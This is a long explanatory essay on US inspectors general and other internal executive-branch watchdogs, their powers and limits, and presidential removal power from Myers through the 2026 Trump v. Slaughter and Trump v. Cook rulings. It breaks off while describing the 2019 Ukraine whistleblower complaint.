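# Inspectors General, Internal Watchdogs and the President's Power to Remove Them

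## What internal watchdogs are and what they can do

Internal watchdogs are offices inside the executive branch of the United States government that examine the branch's conduct. Their staff audit spending, investigate misconduct, review surveillance programs and judge whether proposed actions are lawful. The president appoints and can dismiss the heads of the most powerful of these offices, which raises the question of whether they can check the president. The question matters most for secret programs, because judges, reporters and most members of Congress may not know that there is anything to check. Past cases mainly involve surveillance, and a future one could involve a government project to build advanced AI. Some lawyers argue that the president must be able to control and dismiss everyone who uses executive power, because they read the Constitution as giving all of that power to the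 president. This reading is called the unitary executive theory.

Inspectors general are the most numerous of the watchdogs. An inspector general heads an audit and investigation office inside a federal agency and reports both to the head of that agency and to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of these posts, all created by statute. The president nominates and the Senate confirms 35 inspectors general, including those of the Defense and Justice Departments, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency. Agency heads appoint the other 35, mostly at smaller bodies such as the Peace Corps. Whoever appoints an inspector general can usually also dismiss them.

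The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or Privacy Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, was also created by statute. According to the board's *History and Mission*, the president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent for staggered six-year terms, and they must come from different political parties. Congress placed the board inside the Executive Office of the President in 2004 and made it an independent agency within the executive branch in 2007. Its members may read classified records and report twice a year to the president and Congress, but their role is to review and advise.

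The Intelligence Oversight Board has a weaker legal basis. It exists by executive order, which a president can issue, rewrite or revoke without Congress. Gerald Ford created it in 1976, after congressional investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies. The president picks its few members without a Senate vote, and they report to the president, not Congress, on intelligence activity that may be unlawful.

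Government lawyers are watchdogs in a looser sense, since their main work is to advise, but a program might not go ahead if they call it illegal. Each large department has a general counsel, its chief lawyer, who answers to the head of the department. The president usually nominates general counsels and the Senate confirms them. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, ranks above them on disputed questions of law. The executive branch treats its opinions as binding because of the attorney general's statutory duty to give legal advice and long custom. Many of the opinions stay confidential, and neither the office nor the general counsels routinely have to report their doubts to Congress.

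### Four powers

"Checking" a president can mean using any of four distinct powers. The first is learning that a program or an act exists. The second is gaining access to the documents, systems and witnesses needed to judge it. The third is stopping or forbidding it. The fourth is reporting the findings outside the executive branch, to Congress, a court or the public.

An official can have one of these powers without the others. A lawyer whose approval a program needs can block it but may have no lawful way to report it to a congressional committee. An auditor may be able to read every file in a department without having the power to stop the activities they reveal. Even a legal right to see all records is of little use if the official doesn't know which ones to request.

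### The Inspector General Act of 1978

President Jimmy Carter signed the Inspector General Act on October 12, 1978, four years after Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal. Federal News Network's *Inspectors general, a good-government 'experiment,' celebrate 40 years of oversight* (2018) quotes Stu Eizenstat, Carter's former domestic policy adviser, as saying that Carter saw Watergate as not only a break-in and a cover-up but also "the misuse of the IRS and the CIA against domestic enemies."

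The Act also grew out of more routine administrative problems. According to the Congressional Research Service, House investigators found mismanagement and weak auditing at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and recommended putting all its auditors and investigators under one official who ran no programs. Congress did so in 1976, repeated the arrangement at the new Department of Energy in 1977, and extended it to twelve more agencies in 1978. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to remove the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work for the person whose programs they audit.

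This second origin shaped the law more than Watergate did. In *Memorandum on the Inspector General Act of 1978*, Carter (1978) told the heads of the twelve agencies to carry out the Act and named fraud, waste and inefficiency as the priority. The twelve were civilian bodies such as the Department of Agriculture, NASA and the Small Business Administration, and did not include the CIA or the Treasury, the parent department of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Congress had designed the office to track money through grants and contracts, and only later extended it to the military, prosecutors and intelligence agencies. The Defense Department got an inspector general under the Act in 1982, the Justice Department and the Treasury in 1988, and the CIA, under a separate statute, in 1989.

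Inspectors general mainly conduct audits, inspections and investigations. The Congressional Research Service illustrates each with an example from the Department of Veterans Affairs. In an audit, the inspector general's staff examined how long veterans waited for care at several hospitals in one region. In an inspection, they reviewed access to care and its quality at a single medical center. In an investigation, they examined whether employees at one center had manipulated waiting times to meet targets. Audits and inspections usually lead to recommendations, while an investigation can lead to a prosecution or a dismissal.

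The work may begin with a statutory mandate, a request from Congress, an employee's complaint or the inspector general's own suspicion. Inspectors general must protect the identity of employees who complain, which helps them learn about closed programs, where an employee with doubts may be the only source. The Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, places each inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency head, but the same section forbids that head to prevent an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. A few agency heads have an exception for national security and similar matters. Inspectors general also hire their own staff, take advice from their own lawyers and draw up their own budget requests, which the president must show to Congress alongside the amount he proposes.

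The U.S. Code gives an inspector general access to all records available to the agency that relate to its programs. A secrecy law overrides this right only if it expressly names the inspector general and limits the right. Inspectors general may also take statements under oath and subpoena documents from contractors, grantees and other outsiders, but not from federal agencies. A federal court can enforce these subpoenas. The general subpoena power does not cover testimony, so the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) backed a bill to let inspectors general summon witnesses.

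If someone in the agency unreasonably refuses a request for records, the inspector general reports the refusal to the agency head, who may be the person behind it. Since 2022, an inspector general who is still waiting for the records 30 days later must also notify Congress, according to the *Presidential Transition Handbook* (2024) from CIGIE, the council that coordinates inspectors general and handles complaints against them.

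An inspector general can report problems to Congress as well as to the agency head, and must keep both "fully and currently informed" of serious ones. Every six months the inspector general writes a report that covers, among other things, recommendations the agency has not carried out and any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office. The agency head has 30 days to send the report to Congress, and may add comments but not change the text. Most inspectors general must also post finished audits and recommendations online within three days, though they may not publish classified material.

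Inspectors general use the seven-day letter for emergencies. An inspector general who becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head immediately. Under the U.S. Code, the head must then send the report, with any comments, to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days. The report may embarrass the agency head, but one who fails to forward it breaks the law and risks exposure, because inspectors general also testify before committees and brief members directly. Nothing in the Act permits anyone to withhold information from Congress.

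Presidents have both welcomed and objected to this reporting line. Reagan (1988) praised the inspectors general when he signed amendments that enlarged the system, but warned that the reporting requirements could interfere with the president's control over deliberations inside the executive branch. He argued that officials may stop airing their disagreements if they expect Congress to read them. The objection has some force, because a president needs candid advice and a reporting duty broad enough to expose misconduct will sometimes expose ordinary disagreements too.

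### What inspectors general cannot do

An inspector general cannot halt a program or, according to CIGIE, compel an agency to carry out a recommendation. The agency must reply, but it may disagree. By law, the agency head has six months to decide what to do about each audit finding and twelve months from the date of the report to finish doing it. If the head misses the second deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in semiannual reports until the agency acts. An agency that fails to act therefore faces publicity or, if the subject is secret, the attention of a few congressional committees.

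Inspectors general cannot settle what the law is. They and their own lawyers may conclude that a program is illegal, but the agency follows its general counsel and the Office of Legal Counsel. In *Statement on Signing the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008*, Bush (2008) approved a section on inspectors general's right to their own legal advice, but wrote that each agency also needs a way to reach "a single, final authoritative determination" of the law.

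Inspectors general also cannot prosecute. Many have agents who carry guns and make arrests, but an inspector general who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a federal crime must report it to the attorney general, whose department decides whether to bring charges. The attorney general, a presidential appointee, can also suspend the agents' police powers on finding that an office no longer qualifies for them or has broken the guidelines, and no court may review that finding.

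Even so, a report can change how an agency behaves. In May 2014, after a doctor alleged that the veterans' hospital in Phoenix was hiding long waits, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that at least 1,700 veterans there were waiting for a primary care appointment without appearing on the official list. The secretary, Eric Shinseki, ordered the hospital to attend to those veterans immediately. Two days later he began removing its leaders and stopped using waiting times to evaluate health staff, because the targets had given managers a reason to falsify the figures. He resigned the same day. The inspector general had no authority to order any of these steps. The report worked because it was public, members of both parties were angry, and nobody at the top of the government wanted the false lists to continue. It is much harder for a report to change a program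 that the president personally wants.

### No inspector general for the White House

No inspector general covers the White House. The statutory list of agencies that must have one omits the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs and offices that includes the National Security Council. Of the 70 inspector general posts that existed in 2026, the Congressional Research Service shows none in the Executive Office. An inspector general can use the Defense Department's records to examine what the department did on White House instructions, but has little access to the discussions that led to those instructions.

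Vindman (2021), in *A White House Inspector General for Accountability*, described the gap from experience. As deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, Yevgeny Vindman carried out sensitive investigations at the direction of the White House Counsel, the president's official lawyer. He wrote that he was on loan from the Defense Department and in no position to act as a watchdog. The counsel's office was too busy with executive orders and legislation to make investigation a core task. Yet he thought that a fully independent inspector general in the White House would raise "a thorny constitutional issue", because it would make the president answer to an office partly under Congress. He proposed a weaker version, with full access to records but no duty to report to Congress. Of the four powers, that office could learn and gain access, but it could not stop anything, and it could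 tell outsiders only by referring suspected offenses to the attorney general.

Bills to fill the gap have tended to come from the party that does not hold the presidency. Republicans introduced the *White House Inspector General Act of 1996* (listed in ProPublica's database of bills) during Bill Clinton's presidency. It would have kept the new inspector general under the president's direction on national security, policy making and open criminal investigations. Democrats introduced *H.R. 3735* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) during Donald Trump's second term, and a Senate bill followed a month later. *Sen. Schiff Introduces Bill to Install Inspector General in the Executive Office* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2025) lists Vindman, by then a congressman, among the sponsors of the Senate bill's House companion. None of these bills has become law.

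### Appointment and removal

Legal disputes over dismissing these officials distinguish between principal and inferior officers. A principal officer, such as a cabinet secretary, answers only to the president. The president nominates principal officers, who need Senate confirmation. An inferior officer works under another official below the president; the term refers to supervision and has little to do with importance. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers.

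Inspectors general do not fit neatly into the distinction between principal and inferior officers. They work under the "general supervision" of the agency head, which suggests they are inferior officers, but that supervision does not extend to their audits and investigations, and half of them require Senate confirmation. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency notes that no statute defines "general supervision". An official's classification affects how far Congress may protect that official from dismissal, the wider dispute that reached the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

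For-cause protection means that an official can be dismissed only for reasons listed in law, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. An official who has it and is fired for unwelcome findings can argue in court that the firing was illegal. Of the 70 inspectors general, only the one at the Postal Service has this protection, and removing that person also requires the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission. When Congress considered giving the protection to more inspectors general in 2007, the White House threatened a veto. It said, in a statement quoted in Government Executive's *White House threatens to veto bill on IG independence* (2007), that the provision raised "grave constitutional concerns" because it cut into the president's duty to supervise executive officers. A rule that blocks political firings may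 also make it harder to remove an inspector general who is bad at the job.

For most inspectors general, the law instead requires the president to give Congress 30 days' written notice, with specific reasons, before removing them. Only the two intelligence committees receive the notice for the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community. Custom adds some protection, since for more than 40 years inspectors general typically stayed in office when a new president arrived. But the statute plainly allows the president to remove them and does not limit the reasons he may give. During the 30 days, members of Congress can hold hearings, press the White House or hold up its nominees. If the president does not change his mind, the inspector general leaves when the 30 days end.

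## Trump v. Slaughter and the theory of full presidential control

To do more than delay the firing of a watchdog, Congress would have to limit dismissal to good cause. Americans have argued since 1789 about whether the Constitution allows such limits. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court largely settled the question for the heads of federal agencies, in the president's favor. The Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, for any reason or none. Congress had protected them since 1914. The majority relied on the unitary executive theory, and its reasoning may apply to many other officials.

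### The case for presidential control

Defenders of the theory start with the Vesting Clause, which opens Article II of the Constitution and places "the executive Power" in one president. They take this to mean all of the executive power. Article II's Take Care Clause also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." No president can carry out every federal law alone, so he needs subordinates. If he cannot dismiss a subordinate who defies him or does the job badly, they argue, that person is using the president's power against his wishes and preventing him from fulfilling his duty. On this view, the power to remove officials follows from the design of the office, although no clause explicitly grants it.

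The defenders also point out that the drafters rejected an executive council. In 1787 most states had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a similar arrangement because they feared that a single executive would become a king, but the convention chose a single president. Alexander Hamilton defended the choice in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging the states to ratify the Constitution. He argued that a council would hide misconduct instead of preventing it, because when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and the public cannot tell who is responsible.

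Supporters of full presidential control draw their main historical evidence from the First Congress, which debated in 1789 who could remove the new department heads. Some members thought the Senate must consent to removals, since it consented to appointments. Others thought Congress could choose any arrangement it liked. James Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power and that Congress had no right to reduce it. The House began with a bill that made the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President." Madison's allies then got those words deleted, because the wording might suggest that Congress was granting the power. In the final law, Congress specified only who would keep the department's records if the president removed the secretary, which assumed that he could. Congress used the same formula for the War and Treasury Departments. Lawyers call this the Decision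 of 1789.

The theory also rests on a democratic argument. Voters elect the president but not commissioners, inspectors general or agency lawyers. If these officials answer to the president and the president answers to the voters, the public knows whom to blame. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argued that protection from removal had produced officials who set policy, brought cases and judged them "with no meaningful check on their power." By the same reasoning, an inspector general whom no elected person can dismiss might chase trivial cases or favor one party, and voters could do nothing about it.

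This argument is weakest for secret programs. Voters cannot punish a president for something they never hear about, and a president in a second term will not face them again. Hamilton wanted a single executive partly because one person can act in secret and partly because the public can more easily discover one person's misconduct. In a classified program, the secrecy he valued makes misconduct harder to discover.

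### The case against

In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, noted that the only removal procedure in the Constitution is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Congress also creates federal offices by law and decides what they do, and she saw no reason why it could not set the terms on which their holders leave. She argued that the phrase "executive Power" does not settle the matter, because English kings held executive power too and Parliament often restricted their ability to dismiss even senior officials. She read the Take Care Clause as imposing a duty to follow the laws, including laws that limit removal.

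The founders' statements on removal conflict. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, answered that "displace" may have meant "replace," and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as an executive power. The Comptroller of the Treasury checked the government's accounts and was perhaps the nearest thing the early republic had to an internal auditor. Madison said in 1789 that there might be strong reasons for the Comptroller not to serve at the president's pleasure, since the work resembled a judge's. Roberts answered that Madison's proposal gave the Comptroller a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President." Sotomayor pointed out that Thomas Jefferson, as president, said he had no right to interfere in the Comptroller's work, so the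 office's independence may have depended on the president's restraint.

The majority and the dissent both cited Saikrishna Prakash on the Decision of 1789. The majority quoted a 2023 article by Prakash and Aditya Bamzai, which concluded that the three statutes implicitly recognized a constitutional power to remove executive officers. The dissent quoted Prakash's 2006 finding that the decision "did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify" that power. The two statements are compatible. The First Congress rejected the idea that a president must ask the Senate before firing a secretary, but it did not vote on whether a law could limit the reasons for a firing. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives the president, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon. But the Constitution does not expressly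 grant a removal power, as it does the pardon power. The evidence from 1789 is therefore good on the Senate's role but much weaker on for-cause protection.

Congress began to use such protection regularly in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. The president could remove its five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Federal Reserve followed in 1913 and the FTC in 1914, and dozens of agencies now have similar rules. Sotomayor argued that when Congress and presidents of both parties have agreed on a practice for so long, it should settle an unclear constitutional question. The majority responded by citing *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down the legislative veto, a device that let Congress cancel executive actions without passing a law. Congress had written it into statutes nearly 300 times over 50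 years. Sotomayor thought this was a poor comparison because the legislative veto broke an explicit rule about how Congress passes laws.

She also accepted that accountability to the president matters, but said that other values do too. A body that judges companies or grants licenses may act more fairly if its members do not fear for their jobs. She quoted Joseph Story, an early Supreme Court justice, who feared that unlimited removal power would turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president."

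### From Myers to Collins

The Supreme Court first took up the constitutional question in depth in *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the president to get the Senate's consent before removing certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his lost pay. The Court struck down the law. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president must be able to remove officials for whom he "can not continue to be responsible." Although the case concerned a Senate veto over removals, Taft's reasoning was broad enough to also rule out laws that limit the reasons for which a president may remove an official.

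Nine years later the Court narrowed that reasoning in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, in a one-line letter that gave no reason. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for back pay. A unanimous Court ruled for the estate. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the FTC used no part of the executive power. It helped Congress by filling in the details of laws and by investigating and reporting, a role he called "quasi-legislative," and it helped the courts by judging companies, a role he called "quasi-judicial." He added that a person who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence," a practical point that applies to any watchdog.

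*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned a watchdog, the independent counsel. Congress had created these prosecutors after Watergate to investigate suspected crimes by senior officials, and it allowed the attorney general to remove them only for good cause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven of the eight justices who took part, set aside Sutherland's labels and asked whether the restriction stopped the president from doing his constitutional job. He found that it did not, because the independent counsel was an inferior officer with a narrow task and the attorney general could still dismiss one who misbehaved. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone, arguing that prosecution is a purely executive power and that the Constitution gives the president all of that power. In later cases, the Court moved toward his position.

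The Court began to narrow Congress's options in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The board regulates the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove board members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for cause. The president could therefore neither fire a board member nor hold the commissioners responsible for failing to do so. The Court struck down the board members' protection and left the commissioners' in place. The ruling makes it harder for Congress to protect an investigator inside an agency whose leaders are also protected from removal.

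In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court considered an agency led by one protected director instead of a commission. Chief Justice Roberts described removal at will as the general rule, with one exception for expert commissions that do not use substantial executive power and another for inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration. The bureau's director fit neither exception, so the Court struck down the director's protection.

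*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court held that the extent of an agency's power does not decide the question, even though defenders of the director's protection argued that this agency had much less power over the public than the consumer bureau. But the Court did not cancel everything the agency had done under a protected director, because challengers had to show that the protection had harmed them. A few weeks later, Joe Biden relied on this line of cases to fire Andrew Saul, the commissioner of Social Security, who had similar legal protection.

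### The firings of 2025

Donald Trump went further in his second term and dismissed dozens of protected members of commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One of the first cases to reach the Supreme Court involved Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel. The office protects federal employees who report wrongdoing and, despite its name, does not conduct prosecutions like those of the Justice Department's special counsels. The president could lawfully remove its head only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the White House dismissed Dellinger on February 7, 2025, in an email that gave no reason.

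Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington put Dellinger back in office within days. The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the Court postponed a decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, dissented and doubted that a district court could order an official's reinstatement at all. On March 1 Judge Jackson ruled the firing illegal, reasoning that the person who protects whistleblowers cannot do the job while fearing an arbitrary dismissal. An appeals court suspended her ruling four days later, and Dellinger gave up the case. He had used his few extra weeks in office to ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, to reinstate thousands of employees whom the Department of Agriculture had dismissed, and the board did so temporarily.

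Cathy Harris, a member of that board, was fighting her own dismissal. So was Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Lower courts reinstated both, following *Humphrey's Executor*. In May 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend those orders. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* quotes the majority's statement that the president may remove executive officers without cause, "subject to narrow exceptions recognized by our precedents." The majority also thought the government would suffer more from a dismissed official who kept using executive power than a wrongly dismissed official would suffer from being kept out of work.

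That way of weighing harm largely leaves out the people who rely on an agency's independence, and it favors the president in almost any dispute over a firing. In September 2025 the Court also let Slaughter's dismissal stand for the time being and agreed to hear her case. ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* reported that the Court declined to hear early appeals from Harris and Wilcox. Presidents could now remove such officials in practice, although *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally the law.

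### The decision of June 29, 2026

Trump first nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. The law allows no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party. In March 2025 he fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the only other Democrat on the commission. He accused neither of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Bedoya later formally resigned, so only Slaughter's claim reached the justices.

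Roberts accepted the unitary executive theory in nearly the form its defenders give it. He still had to say which powers are executive, and he wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties." The FTC does this when it writes binding rules, such as those on how websites obtain parents' consent to collect children's data, and when it investigates companies and judges them in its own proceedings. It also sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

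Little of *Humphrey's Executor* survived the decision. The majority read it as covering only agencies that use no executive power, and wrote that if anything more was left of the case, "we overrule it." Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the precedent for 90 years when it designed agencies. Roberts replied that Congress cannot acquire part of the president's power by using it for a long time. He added that officials whom the president cannot control remain subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. Inspectors general, who must report to Congress, are open to the same criticism.

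Slaughter proposed that courts should accept any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts objected that Congress could then take control of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department away from the president. Sotomayor answered that nothing of the kind had happened in the 90 years since *Humphrey's Executor*, and that *Morrison* already let courts strike down a limit that stopped a president from doing his job. Her reply is persuasive about the past but less so about the future, because "reasonable" would give judges little guidance if Congress did try to take such control away.

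Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. Congress has given commissions the power to make rules and decide cases as well as to enforce the law, perhaps because it expected them to be independent. The president now controls all of these powers. Gorsuch wrote that a company that displeases the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution based on a rule from a third. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wanted the courts to enforce limits instead on how much lawmaking and judging Congress may hand to agencies.

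Sotomayor thought the majority had removed one part of the agencies' design and left the rest unable to work. A rule that a commission must include both parties means little if the president can fire every member from the opposing party. After the firings, the FTC had two members, both Republicans. She also argued that presidents already had plenty of influence over the agencies. They usually choose the chair and shape the budget, and the FTC's priorities had changed with each administration even when its members were protected from removal.

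### Trump v. Cook and the Federal Reserve

The Court reached the opposite result for the central bank on the same day. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve. A housing official had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. The law gives governors 14-year terms and lets the president remove them only "for cause." A district judge ordered that Cook stay in office while she sued, and five justices left that order in place in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

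Roberts wrote this opinion too and based the distinction on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 under directors who answered only to private stockholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage a national bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the founders had deliberately kept monetary policy out of the president's hands and that the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement. He added that the Court was not approving any new regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that had little to do with monetary policy.

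Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Sotomayor joined the opinion in *Cook* but asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the founders' distrust of political interference should count only for monetary policy. The majority answers that an agency needs both an early precedent and a good reason for independence. That test does not favor watchdogs, because Congress created the modern inspectors general in the 1970s and, on the majority's reading, the president could have dismissed even the early Comptroller.

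*Cook* also clarified what for-cause protection requires where it is valid. The government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, and that almost any concern about an official's conduct or fitness would count as cause. The majority rejected both claims. The cause must show that the person is unfit for the post, not merely that the president would prefer someone "more congenial." An official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must also receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet that standard. The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were true or serious enough to justify removal, and Trump may try again to remove her after giving her a hearing.

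### Questions the Court left open

The *Slaughter* majority said it was not deciding the status of officials who were not before it. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join that part of the opinion. Several of the questions the majority left open matter more to watchdogs than the ruling on the FTC does.

*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court held that Congress may protect an inferior officer appointed by a department head, and *Morrison* confirmed that some inferior officers can have protection. *Slaughter* overruled neither case, and Gorsuch described its holding as one about principal officers. But the majority quoted with approval Madison's image of a chain running from "the lowest officers" up to the president, and at argument the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic of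 his position extended to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether a president may personally fire someone appointed by a department head, since by tradition the power to remove belongs to whoever appoints. The Postal Service's inspector general, the only inspector general with for-cause protection, could become a test case.

Bodies that only investigate or advise may fall outside the rule. The majority cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may just help Congress make laws. A board that studies a program and writes a report enforces nothing against private parties. But the majority also described investigative powers as typically executive when it criticized *Humphrey's Executor*. It wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work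 but may not "foist those agencies upon the President." An independent investigator might therefore be protected from removal by the President only outside the executive branch, where it would have a harder time seeing the branch's secrets. The Privacy Board, which mainly reviews and advises, has a better claim to an exception than inspectors general, who can also subpoena outsiders and whose agents make arrests.

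The ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants, who include most of the auditors and investigators in these offices and many of the employees who bring them complaints. The law generally protects such employees from arbitrary dismissal. Without that protection, an office could lose its staff even if its leader were secure. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for these protections. Presidents can also weaken them without a court ruling. Gorsuch noted that the executive branch had already moved to place "tens of thousands" of additional positions in a category of policy-related jobs that lacks the usual protection.

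Finally, a protected official needs a court that can undo an illegal firing. The government argued in *Slaughter* that judges may not reinstate an illegally fired official, which would leave back pay as the main remedy. The majority did not need to decide this because it found the dismissal lawful. In *Cook* it held that a court may keep a Federal Reserve governor in office during a lawsuit if she is likely to win. Roberts relied on an old distinction between courts of law, which decided who held an office, and courts of equity, which could protect the person already in it until that decision. He also relied on the special need for an independent central bank, so other officials might not get the same treatment. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless reads the ruling as applying more widely to removed officers. It notes that the justices also let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the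 Copyright Office, stay in her job while she sued, without ruling on the merits.

How quickly a court acts matters a great deal. Cook had a court order 15 days after Trump's letter and never stopped serving. Slaughter spent most of the 15 months between her dismissal and the final ruling out of office. Even if she had won, she could not have cast the votes she had missed, and an investigator reinstated after that long might have found that a successor had closed the case.

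## The 2020 removals and the law Congress passed in response

The Inspector General Act has let presidents dismiss inspectors general since 1978, long before *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress tried to discourage improper removals by requiring presidents to explain them. Donald Trump showed how weak that restraint was in spring 2020, when he removed two inspectors general and replaced two acting ones within six weeks. Acting inspectors general serve temporarily, and the Senate has not confirmed them for that post.

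### Reagan, Obama and the 30-day rule

In 1977 the Justice Department objected even to a bill that would have made the president report his reasons for a removal, calling it "an improper restriction" on his power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021), the House dropped the requirement and the Senate restored it. Under the 1978 law, the president had to give Congress his reasons but could wait until after the removal. The Senate committee expected a better reason than wanting to be rid of someone whose work "embarrasses the executive," though it did not insist on good cause.

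Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on January 20, 1981, the day he took office. L. H. Fountain, chair of the House Committee on Government Operations, and the committee's senior Republican both warned that Reagan might be politicizing the post. The dispute faded after Reagan renominated five of the people he had dismissed, but Fountain still thought the removals had done harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) quotes his complaint that inspectors general now looked like "political appointees, who expect to be removed with each change in administrations." No new president repeated the mass removal until 2025.

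In 2008 Congress required presidents to give their reasons at least 30 days before removing an inspector general. The Senate committee behind the change wanted time for "an appropriate dialogue" if a removal looked political. But the law did not define an adequate reason, and it expressly allowed any other lawful "personnel action" during the 30 days. Presidents of both parties later relied on these gaps.

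In June 2009 Barack Obama made the first known removal under the new rule when he removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson summarized Walpin's account in *Gerald Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services* (2011). A White House lawyer telephoned him on June 10, gave him an hour to resign or be fired, and explained only that it was "time to move on." The White House cut off his access to his office, staff and email that day and put him on paid leave. On June 11 Obama wrote to Congress that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in Walpin and would remove him in 30 days.

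The timing looked suspicious because Walpin had led a 2008 investigation, Fox News reported, into the alleged misuse of AmeriCorps money at St. HOPE Academy, a nonprofit founded by Kevin Johnson, an Obama supporter. Republican investigators in Congress later saw an "appearance of cronyism," according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Firing of the Inspector General*. The White House said the agency's bipartisan board had unanimously asked for a review of Walpin after he seemed "confused, disoriented, unable to answer questions" at a meeting in May. A federal prosecutor had also referred his conduct to the committee that investigates inspectors general.

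The White House gave the board's reasons only after senators of both parties complained about the first letter. Senator Joseph Lieberman, whose committee oversaw the law, was then satisfied that the administration had followed "both the spirit and the letter of the law" on notice, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Comments on Walpin Firing*. By then Walpin had lost control of his office.

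Walpin sued to get his job back and lost. Henderson, writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, held that paid leave was not removal, because the law delayed only the formal end of his employment and gave him no right to keep working until then. She also held that lost confidence in him was a sufficient reason to give Congress for removing him. Walpin had asked for a court order that requires a "clear and indisputable" right, so the court did not have to decide how best to read the law. The Trump White House nevertheless used the ruling as a guide to what a president could do.

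### Michael Atkinson and the Ukraine complaint

Michael Atkinson was the inspector general of the intelligence community, responsible for work that spans the intelligence agencies. On August 12, 2019, his office received a complaint from a CIA employee about a phone call between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complaint alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election.

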